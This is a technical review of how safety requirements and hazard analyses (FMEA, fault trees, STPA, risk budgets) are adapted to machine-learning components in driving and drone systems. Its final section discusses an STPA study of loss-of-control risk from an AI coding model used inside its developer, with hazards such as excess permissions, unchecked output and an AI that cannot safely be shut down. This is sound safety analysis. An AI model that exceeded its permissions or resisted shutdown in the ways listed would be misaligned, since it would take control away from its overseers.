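The anomaly detector is a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. Because it was trained on the same images as the pedestrian detector, it rebuilds objects like those in the images well and other objects badly. If the rebuilt image differs too much from the original, SMIRK treats the object as an anomaly and does not brake. SMIRK needs this check to meet its limit on false detections, because the pedestrian detector alone sometimes mistakes a pyramid for a person.

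But the anomaly detector makes SMIRK miss almost 18 times as many pedestrians within 50 metres. Over all distances, it added 2,762 misses in the final test, and 2,546 of those involved a male road worker. The other two pedestrian figures in the test were a woman in business clothes and a child. The figures used for training were two men and a woman in everyday or office clothes, so the road worker probably looked too unfamiliar. The requirement to reject anything that does not resemble the training data therefore conflicts with the requirement to identify pedestrians whatever their appearance.

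SMIRK found the road worker in about 96 percent of images and braked for him in all four of the main test drives that included him. But once it rejects an object, it ignores that object for the rest of the encounter, so a single wrong rejection can be enough for the vehicle to hit someone.

The limit on sequences relates most closely to the hazard because it concerns runs of misses. It is also the only limit whose written and tested versions differ. The written requirement is that at least 99 percent of five-image sequences contain no more than one miss, but the test tables allow 3 percent to contain more. The complete component has more than one miss in 2.3 percent of sequences, so it passes the test but fails the written requirement. Borg and colleagues also don't link this limit to any data requirement, although the training images affect which people the detector will miss repeatedly.

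Even without the anomaly detector, the misses are clustered. The pedestrian detector misses 0.18 percent of pedestrians within 50 metres, but 16 percent of those at the edge of the picture. Both groups contain 165 misses, so they are probably the same images.

### What a simulated country road leaves out

SMIRK also drove through 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, which the developers selected from 2,430 combinations of conditions. It braked at the first opportunity every time and avoided 23 collisions. The detector met its requirements in both of the encounters that ended in a collision. In one, a pedestrian stepped out 15 metres away, and SMIRK slowed from 11 to 3 metres per second before hitting them. In the other, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and SMIRK hit them at almost its original speed of 16 metres per second.

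SMIRK's operational design domain is deliberately narrow. It covers driving at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who moves in a straight line at constant speed. The final test used 208,884 images, but they contain only three different people, so the test provides little evidence of how the detector would handle anyone else.

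The tests for needless braking are weaker still. The only objects SMIRK had to ignore were cubes, cones, pyramids and spheres, and the simulated scenes contained nothing that wasn't scripted. On a real road it would also encounter shadows, signs, bushes and pictures of people. Borg and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that all their simulated pedestrians had the same radar signature. They expect the requirements to carry over to real cars better than the data would.

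### Two attempts to derive the thresholds

*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), also from York, starts from a numerical limit for the whole car. It covers a system that keeps a car centred in its lane on an American highway, using a learned component to find the lane markings. BSI, the British standards body, published Hawkins's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (2025), a worked example of ISO/PAS 8800 for a car that has to recognise stop signs.

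| Level | Lane centring (York) | Stop signs (BSI) |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Leave the safe area less than once in 100 million hours | Miss no more than a permitted number of signs per 1,000 miles |
| Perception | Be wrong about the car's sideways position by more than 0.66 m for at most 143 images in a row | Detect signs in 95% of images within 80 m, place them within 1.2 m, and rarely report one that is not there |
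| Model | Accuracy of at least 0.889, recall above 0.910, precision above 0.995 | Mean average precision of at least 0.90 |
| Data | Left to future work | Five requirements, for example an equal number of images of each sign |
| Weakest link | The accuracy figure | One score that stands for three requirements |

Recall is the share of real markings that the model finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are real. The York team assumed that an error on one image makes an error on the next more likely. They set this increase at 5 percent per image and calculated that the model could be wrong at most 2.7 percent of the time, which gives an accuracy of 0.973. They then lowered the requirement to 0.889, citing other safeguards in the system and the results of offline tests. The lower requirement allows about four times as many errors, and the paper contains no calculation showing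 that the safeguards make up for them.

The 0.973 figure is also unreliable. We can reproduce it by multiplying 143 probabilities, each 5 percent larger than the one before, but these exceed 100 percent after about 75 images. If we cap them at 100 percent, the same safety target allows an error rate of about 24 percent instead of 2.7 percent. The result also depends heavily on the 5 percent increase, for which the paper gives no source. Shahbeigi and colleagues recognise that this kind of calculation has limits. They note that if a particular input always triggers an error, that error is certain to persist, so developers have to remove it rather than assign it a probability.

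In the BSI example, the weak point is the step from perception requirements to model requirements. Mean average precision combines recall, precision and how well the predicted boxes fit, so a very precise model can reach 0.90 while missing more signs than the 95 percent requirement allows. Hawkins says the team has to justify the 0.90 threshold against all three perception requirements, but the example does not include that justification. Kurzidem and colleagues consider the score unsuitable for safety because it hides dangerous errors.

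The BSI example goes further than York's on data. One of the five requirements is short but demanding, because the images must cover every viable combination of rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage to the sign. The listed levels of these features allow up to 1,728 combinations. The dataset has about 52,000 images of 43 kinds of sign, taken in Germany, although the car will drive in Britain. Even if every image were usable, there would be fewer than one on average for each kind of sign in each of the 1,728 combinations. The developers filled some of the gaps with artificial rain, fog and glare.

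The 95 percent requirement also doesn't specify how the misses may be distributed across signs. A detector that recognizes each stop sign in 95 percent of its images meets the requirement, but so does one that recognizes 19 signs in every image and never recognizes the twentieth. A car with the second detector will drive through one stop sign in 20.

### When misses are not independent

The following figures are invented. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 5 percent of images, and the car hits her if it misses her five times in a row. If each miss is independent of the others, the probability is

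$$0.05^5 \approx 0.0000003$$

or about 3 in 10 million. But if the misses all come from one condition, such as a low sun that lasts for the whole approach, the first miss guarantees the other four.

| Cause of the misses | Probability of five in a row |
|---|---|
| All independent | About 3 in 10 million |
| A tenth from a condition that lasts the whole approach | About 1 in 200 |
| All from such a condition | 1 in 20 |

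All three detectors would get the same score on a set of separate photographs. In the middle row, the condition is present on only 0.5 percent of approaches but accounts for nearly all the danger. The five images from one camera can fail together from a shared cause, like the two sensors in the fault tree.

Longer runs of misses make the independent figure even less believable. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a system whose tracker loses a stopped car after nine consecutive misses and that crashes after five more. If misses were independent and had a 5 percent rate, the probability of a camera missing the car fourteen times in a row would be about 6 in 10 billion billion.

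Kurzidem and colleagues tested a factory person detector on real data that included many deliberately hard cases. It missed 1,897 of 7,532 people, or about 25 percent. Their limit was one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. They calculated that 0.25⁹ is below 0.00001, so combining nine consecutive images would be enough, provided that the images are statistically independent. But the people the detector missed included one bending to tie a shoe and one hidden behind a box, and both would probably look much the same nine images later.

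The calculation also compares a probability per nine images with a limit per hour. At ten images a second, an hour with someone in view contains 4,000 groups of nine images. Even with full independence, the detector would miss the person in all nine images of a group about once in 60 such hours. Kurzidem and colleagues add cameras at other angles and a motion detector that uses no machine learning, so they do not rely on the calculation alone.

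### Where the thresholds should come from

Engineers disagree about whether to base a threshold on human performance, on a risk budget or on what tests can show.

In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022), Hu, Salay and colleagues base safety requirements on human perception. They showed about 2,000 participants pictures of cars altered in eight ways, such as by frost, blur or a change in brightness, and measured how much alteration people tolerate. The requirement is that a model's accuracy must not fall within that range. For frost, the limit is 0.84 on a scale where 0 means no harmful visible change. The best argument for this approach is that people can recognise a car without being able to define one, so their judgement can replace the missing specification. The approach also exposed weaknesses in 13 existing models that other methods had not detected.

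However, the requirement only compares a model with itself. A model that recognises 60 percent of cars in both clear and frosty pictures meets it. People are also a poor standard in the dark, where a car with radar or lidar could do better. The BSI example requires the detector to be as good in fog as a competent driver, but its evidence is a score on artificially hazy images, with no drivers for comparison.

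A risk budget starts from the harm people will accept. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) takes the aviation limit of one failure in a billion hours for an emergency brake's vision system and divides it among the ways the system can fail, weighted by how often each situation arises. Pai does something similar for a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a no-entry sign. The limit is lenient because the pilots are also looking out, so the learned component is allowed to miss about 2 signs in 10,000. It has twelve images to find each sign in. If six detections were enough and misses were independent, it could be allowed to miss about 12 percent of images, but only 0.02 percent if one condition caused all the misses.

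This is the only one of the three approaches that connects the threshold to someone getting hurt, but the resulting thresholds can be impossible to test. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers need about 3 billion hours of operation without a failure. A million cars each driving an hour a day would take about eight years to reach that total, and a software update could make the result outdated.

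Supporters of test-based thresholds can argue that a requirement does not protect anyone if nobody can check it. Kurzidem and colleagues think it is impossible to derive definite performance requirements for a model in advance, and recommend improving the requirements, data and model in repeated rounds. Werling and colleagues stress that estimating the failure rate of a reliable component takes a lot of data, so engineers must state how uncertain the estimate is. SMIRK braked in its 25 main encounters with pedestrians and in 25 variations with slightly altered values. Even if these 50 encounters had been random, they would show only that SMIRK fails to brake in less than about 6 percent of encounters.

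Developers risk adjusting the threshold to match whatever the model scores. Burton and colleagues distinguish a model's test score from the performance that safety requires, and want evidence that a good score predicts that performance. Test data often share the biases of the training data, so a good score may be a poor predictor of it.

The risk budget seems the best starting point for setting the requirement, and human performance can guide which conditions the tests include. If the test results fall short of what the budget requires, the team should record the difference and compensate for it, for example by adding another kind of sensor or lowering the speed. If the threshold is lowered without such a calculation, as in the York case, it is no longer based on the hazard.

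A team can also change the conditions in which the requirement applies. *From Failure to Alignment* describes simulated tests in which a learned pedestrian-braking system failed for small children, for people crossing from left to right and in bad weather. After each failure, the developers can change the system, the requirement or the assumptions about the world. The paper treats failures in extreme fog as a sign that the assumptions were too loose. Excluding extreme fog removes those failures from the results, but a pedestrian in such fog is no safer unless the car can recognise it and slow down or stop.

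## Hazard analysis methods adapted to learned components

FMEA, fault trees and STPA work best when analysts understand a component's internal workings. They can then list the ways a seal fails, or read a hand-written braking rule to see why it might give the wrong command. A trained detector has no such rule to read, so engineers have adapted the methods to use what they can observe, such as how developers trained the detector and how it behaves in tests.

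### FMEA on the training process

An FMEA worksheet relies on each part having a few recognisable failure modes. For a detector, the obvious ones are missing an object and reporting one that isn't there, but a developer can't tell from either what to change. *Introducing The ML FMEA*, by Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, most of them at the self-driving company Torc Robotics, applies the worksheet to the training process instead. It borrows from process FMEA, which factories use to examine each step in making a part rather than the part itself.

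Schmitt and colleagues divide development into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback on the finished model. For each step, their template lists failure modes, causes and good practices, using guide words such as "missing", "incorrect" and "too little". The team using the template has to work out the ratings and the effect on the vehicle. In this example, the failure mode and the remedy come from Schmitt and colleagues, and the rest is illustrative.

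| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Step | Collect data |
| Failure mode | The collected data are incomplete or insufficient |
| Cause | The test cars drive mostly during office hours |
| Effect on the detector | It has seen few pedestrians at dusk, so it misses people in dark coats for many frames in a row |
| Effect on the car | AEB brakes late or not at all, and the car hits a pedestrian |
| Severity × occurrence × detectability | 5 × 4 × 5 = 100 |
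| Remedy | Collect data from a wide variety of scenarios, including rare ones |

The ratings use the same five-point scales as the collision avoidance worksheet. Detectability gets a 5, the worst rating, because the test images probably come from the same drives as the training images and have the same gap. The detector could score well in testing and still miss the man in the dark coat. If testers collected their own images at dusk, the rating might drop to 2 and the total to 40, even with the same training data.

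The template also covers unsuitable test data, but eight steps later, under validation. A gap in the training data is most dangerous when the test data have the same gap, and a worksheet that treats each failure separately does not show this combination.

The row is useful because developers can act on it before training. In SMIRK, a row about incomplete data might have led developers to include work clothes in the training images, so that the anomaly detector rejected the road worker less often. But the template only recommends variety, so developers still have to realise that clothing matters.

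Some of the suggested remedies don't fit the failures. If developers prepare the input data inadequately, the suggested remedy is to document the preparation, which makes the mistake easier to trace but doesn't correct it. If they choose the wrong algorithm, the suggested remedy is to tune its settings, but it may still perform badly after tuning.

There is no evidence yet that the method makes a detector safer. Schmitt and colleagues leave demonstrating its benefits to future work. They suggest using the template as a checklist and as evidence of a rigorous process. It seems suitable for both, but a completed worksheet shows only that the team considered each step.

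### Fault trees with deficiencies

The basic events in a fault tree are normally failures, but a detector that works as trained and still misses a person has not failed in the usual sense. In *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, Zeller adds a second kind of basic event called a deficiency, which combines a functional insufficiency with the condition that triggers it. Zeller also gives each component its own small tree and connects the trees in the same way as the components, so a camera expert and a brake expert can each write the part they understand.

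Zeller's case study is a rover that brakes automatically to avoid collisions. It measures distances with ultrasonic sensors, detects pedestrians with YOLO, a trained network, and combines the results. The two hazards are a collision and an unintended stop. For each hazard, the analysis finds the minimal cut sets, which may contain failures, deficiencies or both.

As a simplified example, suppose the rover stops if either the camera or the ultrasonic sensor reports someone in the way. The camera's detector may miss a man in a dark coat at dusk because its training images contained few such people. The ultrasonic sensor may miss him because padded clothing reflects sound weakly. These two deficiencies together form a cut set for a collision, and a broken brake actuator forms another by itself.

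If the man's coat is both dark and padded, it triggers both deficiencies. The tree does not show this, because the coat is part of each deficiency's definition and not a separate event. Zeller acknowledges that it is sometimes better to show the insufficiency and the triggering condition separately. That seems the better default for a system that relies on one sensor to back up another.

Zeller's analysis contains no probabilities, because no method for quantifying deficiencies existed yet. When engineers know the triggering condition, they can estimate how often it causes an error by multiplying how often the condition occurs by how often the component errs under it. Suppose 2 percent of the people the rover meets are wearing a dark, padded coat at dusk, and that the detector misses 30 percent of them and the ultrasonic sensor misses 20 percent.

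| Calculation | Probability that both miss |
|---|---|
| Treating the deficiencies as independent | (0.02 × 0.3) × (0.02 × 0.2) = 0.000024 |
| Counting the coat once | 0.02 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.0012 |

The correct figure is 50 times as high, and even that assumes the two sensors' misses are independent among people wearing such coats. The figure applies only where people dress this way, and would be close to zero in a warehouse where everyone wears a reflective vest. The calculation also leaves out any triggering condition that nobody has identified.

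Some engineers assign failure probabilities to learned components in a fault tree. For the system that warns taxiing pilots about no-entry signs, Pai includes the learned component's insufficient performance as a basic event. The probability of this event is a risk budget, which is a limit on how often the component may fail rather than a measure of how well it performs. Pai also assumes that the camera works and that nothing in view resembles a no-entry sign, which excludes two likely sources of error.

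*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) analyses a system for driverless freight trains. The top event of its fault tree is that the system reports a clear track when there is an obstacle. The causes include temporary and permanent hardware faults and the perception software's remaining failures to detect obstacles. Like Pai's tree, it treats detection as a yes-or-no event, so an obstacle detected slightly late must count as either a success or a complete miss.

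### How BMW estimates the risk of a blocked lane

Werling and colleagues think fault trees are useful early in development but too coarse for the final risk estimate, partly because each event in the tree is yes-or-no. BMW used their framework to develop its traffic-jam system and get it approved. The system works at up to 60 km/h and is BMW's first at Level 3, which means the driver may look away but must take over when asked.

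The framework estimates the risk of one hazard scenario at a time. In the main example, the vehicle ahead steers around another stopped between two lanes, and the automated car must notice the stopped vehicle and brake. The example follows the framework's steps, but its figures are only illustrative.

Data from customers' cars show that this happens about once in 50 hours of driving. If the car never reacted, it would always crash, and one crash in ten would kill someone. The team allows this scenario to cause one fatal crash per billion hours of driving, so the car may fail to react in at most one encounter in 2 million. Showing this by testing the whole car would take about 2 million encounters without a failure.

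The car therefore has three separate detection channels, using a camera, a radar and a lidar, and brakes if at least two of them detect the obstacle. Each channel has its own neural network, trained on its own data so that the three are less likely to have the same gaps. The team recreates the scenario 1,000 times on a test track, varying the speeds and positions as they vary in the customer data. If a channel misses the vehicle $k$ times in $n$ encounters, the team estimates its probability of a miss as

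$$\hat{p} = \frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

The formula accounts for the team's limited knowledge by giving a channel with no misses in 1,000 encounters a miss probability of about 0.001 rather than zero. Channels with one and two misses get 0.002 and 0.003. If the channels are independent, at least two of them miss the vehicle in about 1.1 of every 100,000 encounters. Getting the same estimate by testing the whole car would take roughly 100 times as many encounters.

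This is a large reduction, but the result is still about 22 times the permitted rate. By the same formula, each channel would need about 2,450 encounters without a miss to meet the permitted rate.

The result also depends on the channels failing independently. Werling and colleagues note that radar and lidar can both have trouble distinguishing a stationary object from the background. Testing each channel in this scenario accounts for some of that shared difficulty, since the obstacle is always stationary. But three misses in total are far too few to show whether misses tend to coincide. If even 1 percent of a typical channel's misses also affected a second channel, the car would fail to react nearly three times as often.

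The framework also counts late detections as partial successes. At 60 km/h with a deceleration of 7 m/s², the car needs about 20 metres to stop. It hits the obstacle at 30 km/h if it starts braking 15 metres away, and at 42 km/h if it starts 10 metres away. Accident statistics then give the probability of injury at each speed.

The team runs planned experiments to find out what affects the detection distance. In the example, experts suspect four influences on one channel: the stopped vehicle's position, its angle, the car's own speed and rain. Changing one factor at a time over 100 test runs suggests that only position and speed matter. Testing all 16 combinations six times each, for 96 runs, shows that the angle matters too, but only at high speed. The first experiment missed this because it varied the angle only at low speed.

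This is a good way to look for triggering conditions in a learned component because engineers don't need to know how the network works, but they still have to suspect an influence before they can test it.

Finally, the team simulates 100,000 encounters, drawing the conditions and sensor errors from the estimated distributions. The result is 5.6 severe or fatal injuries per 100,000 encounters, or about 1.1 per million hours. This is more than seven times the rate for human drivers in all traffic-jam situations combined, so the design is not acceptable.

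The simulation shows that the car's own speed contributes most to the risk. The customer data show that vehicles stop between lanes because the next lane is congested, so the team limits how much faster the car may drive than the traffic beside it. Lowering the speed limit for the whole system instead would make the system available too rarely.

The simulated injury rate has a margin of error of about 20 percent, which accounts only for randomness in the simulation, not for untested influences or unlisted scenarios. Werling and colleagues know of no method that guarantees a complete list of scenarios.

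BMW's framework has better evidence than the other adaptations because regulators approved a car developed with it. Werling and colleagues report that the system is operating within expected norms on the road, but they don't give the injury rates needed to check the predictions.

### STPA for a drone trained by trial and error

Reinforcement learning trains a controller, called a policy, by trial and error. The policy receives a numerical reward for good results and gradually learns to choose actions that increase it. It may convert sensor readings directly into motor commands, without a separate detector or braking rule. STPA analysts need to name a control action, such as "brake", before they can ask when it would be dangerous. This is a problem when a policy constantly adjusts a drone's motors and has no separate command for avoiding a tree.

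In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) therefore divide the mission into phases instead of dividing up the controller. Their simulated drone delivers a package in a forest, and the phases are flying towards the target, avoiding obstacles, and descending to land. They train the policy on the whole mission but test each phase separately. For the analysis, they treat "obstacle avoidance" as a single control action, which is unsafe if the drone doesn't avoid an obstacle, avoids one that isn't there, or reacts too late or too weakly.

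Senczyszyn and colleagues also search for causes by experiment instead of by reasoning through the control loop. They add disturbances such as wind or sensor noise and look for what the failed flights have in common. They report results for the obstacle phase, in which the drone must get past a single tree.

| Wind speed | Successful flights |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
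| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

The drone succeeded in 90 percent of flights with a cluster of three trees and no wind. The researchers blame most failures on the drone reacting too weakly. In wind it sometimes also reacted too strongly, but their list of unsafe actions does not include that.

The calm flights past one tree are the best argument for the method. All of them succeeded, but the drone came closer to the tree than the permitted 0.25 metres, so it entered a hazardous state without suffering a loss. A test that counted only crashes would have missed this. The researchers detected it because they had listed it as a hazard and were measuring it.

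They still conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in wind of up to 4.5 m/s if the obstacles resemble those in training. This contradicts their own requirement, which the drone breaks even without wind. The sample is also small. Even 20 flights without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14 percent.

The researchers then use the findings to change the training, adding stages with increasing wind, each lasting 3 million simulation steps, and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. They do not report how the retrained drone performed, so it is unknown whether the analysis made it safer. They also do not compare the method with ordinary testing, which could have found the effect of wind without STPA.

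The experiments show that the drone fails more often in wind, but not why. In the cyclist example, STPA traced the problem to a smoothing step that a programmer could change. Retraining the drone changes its whole policy, so improving its performance in wind could make landing worse, and the team would have to test every phase again.

The problem is harder if a system keeps changing after release, because the version in use is no longer the one engineers analysed. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, classify such changes by how much engineers can check beforehand. If a brake switches between approved settings for dry and wet roads, engineers can check both in advance, and the car only has to confirm which one suits the road. If a brake retrains itself while the car is moving, nobody can check the result in advance,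 so the car has to assess each change itself. Schmitt and colleagues recommend switching off this kind of learning, which is the simplest solution if the brake works well enough without it.

### STPA for general-purpose models

Analysts know roughly what situations an emergency brake will be used in, but they can't easily list the contexts in which a general-purpose AI model's actions would be dangerous, because the model can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject.

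Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) narrow the problem in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* by analysing a model that writes code inside the company that developed it. The company is a generic one, described from public documents. They decided against fault trees and FMEA because harm could build up gradually without any part failing, and against estimating probabilities because there are no past catastrophes of this kind to count. They report that STPA needed little adaptation.

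They list six losses:

- intellectual property
- adherence to the company's ethical standards and safety policies
- reputation
- revenue
- regulatory compliance
- human control over the company's infrastructure or code

All six are losses to the developer. Carlucci and colleagues treat deaths and other harm to the public as losses to society, which would need a separate analysis. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) includes broader losses, such as human extinction and economic collapse. The narrower scope keeps the analysis manageable, but a carmaker that used it would list the cost of a recall and omit injuries to cyclists.

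The study lists eight hazards, which is within Leveson and Thomas's recommended limit. Not all of them meet the strict criteria. These are five of them, slightly reworded:

| Hazard | Does it meet the criteria? |
|---|---|
| The AI has more permissions than its task requires | Yes. The company controls this, and an outside attacker who hijacked the AI could exploit it. |
| The company uses the AI's output without effective independent checks | Doubtful. This causes a loss only if the output is harmful. |
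| The safeguards do not match the model's capabilities | Doubtful, because the model must also do something harmful. |
| The AI is working on a problem outside its "validated operational profile" | Yes, if somebody has defined the profile. |
| The company cannot safely shut the AI down or undo its changes | Yes. An outside attack could make a shutdown urgent. |

The doubtful entries describe missing safeguards. A hazard must lead to a loss in some worst-case environment, but the AI is part of the system, not its environment. If the AI's code is harmless, using it unchecked does no damage, whatever happens outside the company. A stricter wording would be "the company's software contains a harmful change". The original wording has a practical advantage, because a company can more easily tell whether it checked the code than whether the code is harmful. But it builds in one solution, checking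 the code, and the team may not look for others.

The analysis produced 22 unsafe control actions and about 250 loss scenarios. A language model drafted the scenarios, the researchers checked them, and another instance of the model grouped them into general types. The text gives about 30 types, but the table lists 35. Several of the types describe accidents in which nothing has failed. For instance, the AI may write code that is harmless by itself but creates a security weakness when combined with the company's existing code.

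Some of the results are inconsistent. For example, one unsafe control action is that the AI writes no code when an engineer gives it a valid task. The study links this to two hazards, mismatched safeguards and work outside the validated profile, but writing no code causes neither. Leveson and Thomas's advice would have been to add a hazard, such as "software that people depend on is missing or unfinished".

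The study also lists no unsafe control actions that stop too soon or last too long. But in one of its scenario types, an operation is interrupted halfway and leaves the system corrupted, which suggests that this category of unsafe control action deserved more attention.

Carlucci and colleagues present their results as candidates for a developer to investigate. They have not confirmed that any of the hazards occur in practice, and they expect other analysts to produce different lists. Their study therefore shows that engineers can apply STPA to such a model, but not how many of the model's hazards the engineers would find.

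The "validated operational profile" replaces the operational design domain. For a car, engineers can define that domain by road type, speed and weather, and the car can measure at least some of these. The study requires the company to define and enforce the profile's limits, but doesn't specify what they should be.

For a coding model, they might include the type of task, the files it may change and how long it may work alone. These are easy to record, but they don't reliably separate safe tasks from dangerous ones. Correcting a typo in a comment and changing one digit of a braking limit could both be one-character edits to the same file. To tell them apart, the company would have to know what each part of the file does and what could happen if the model edited it incorrectly.
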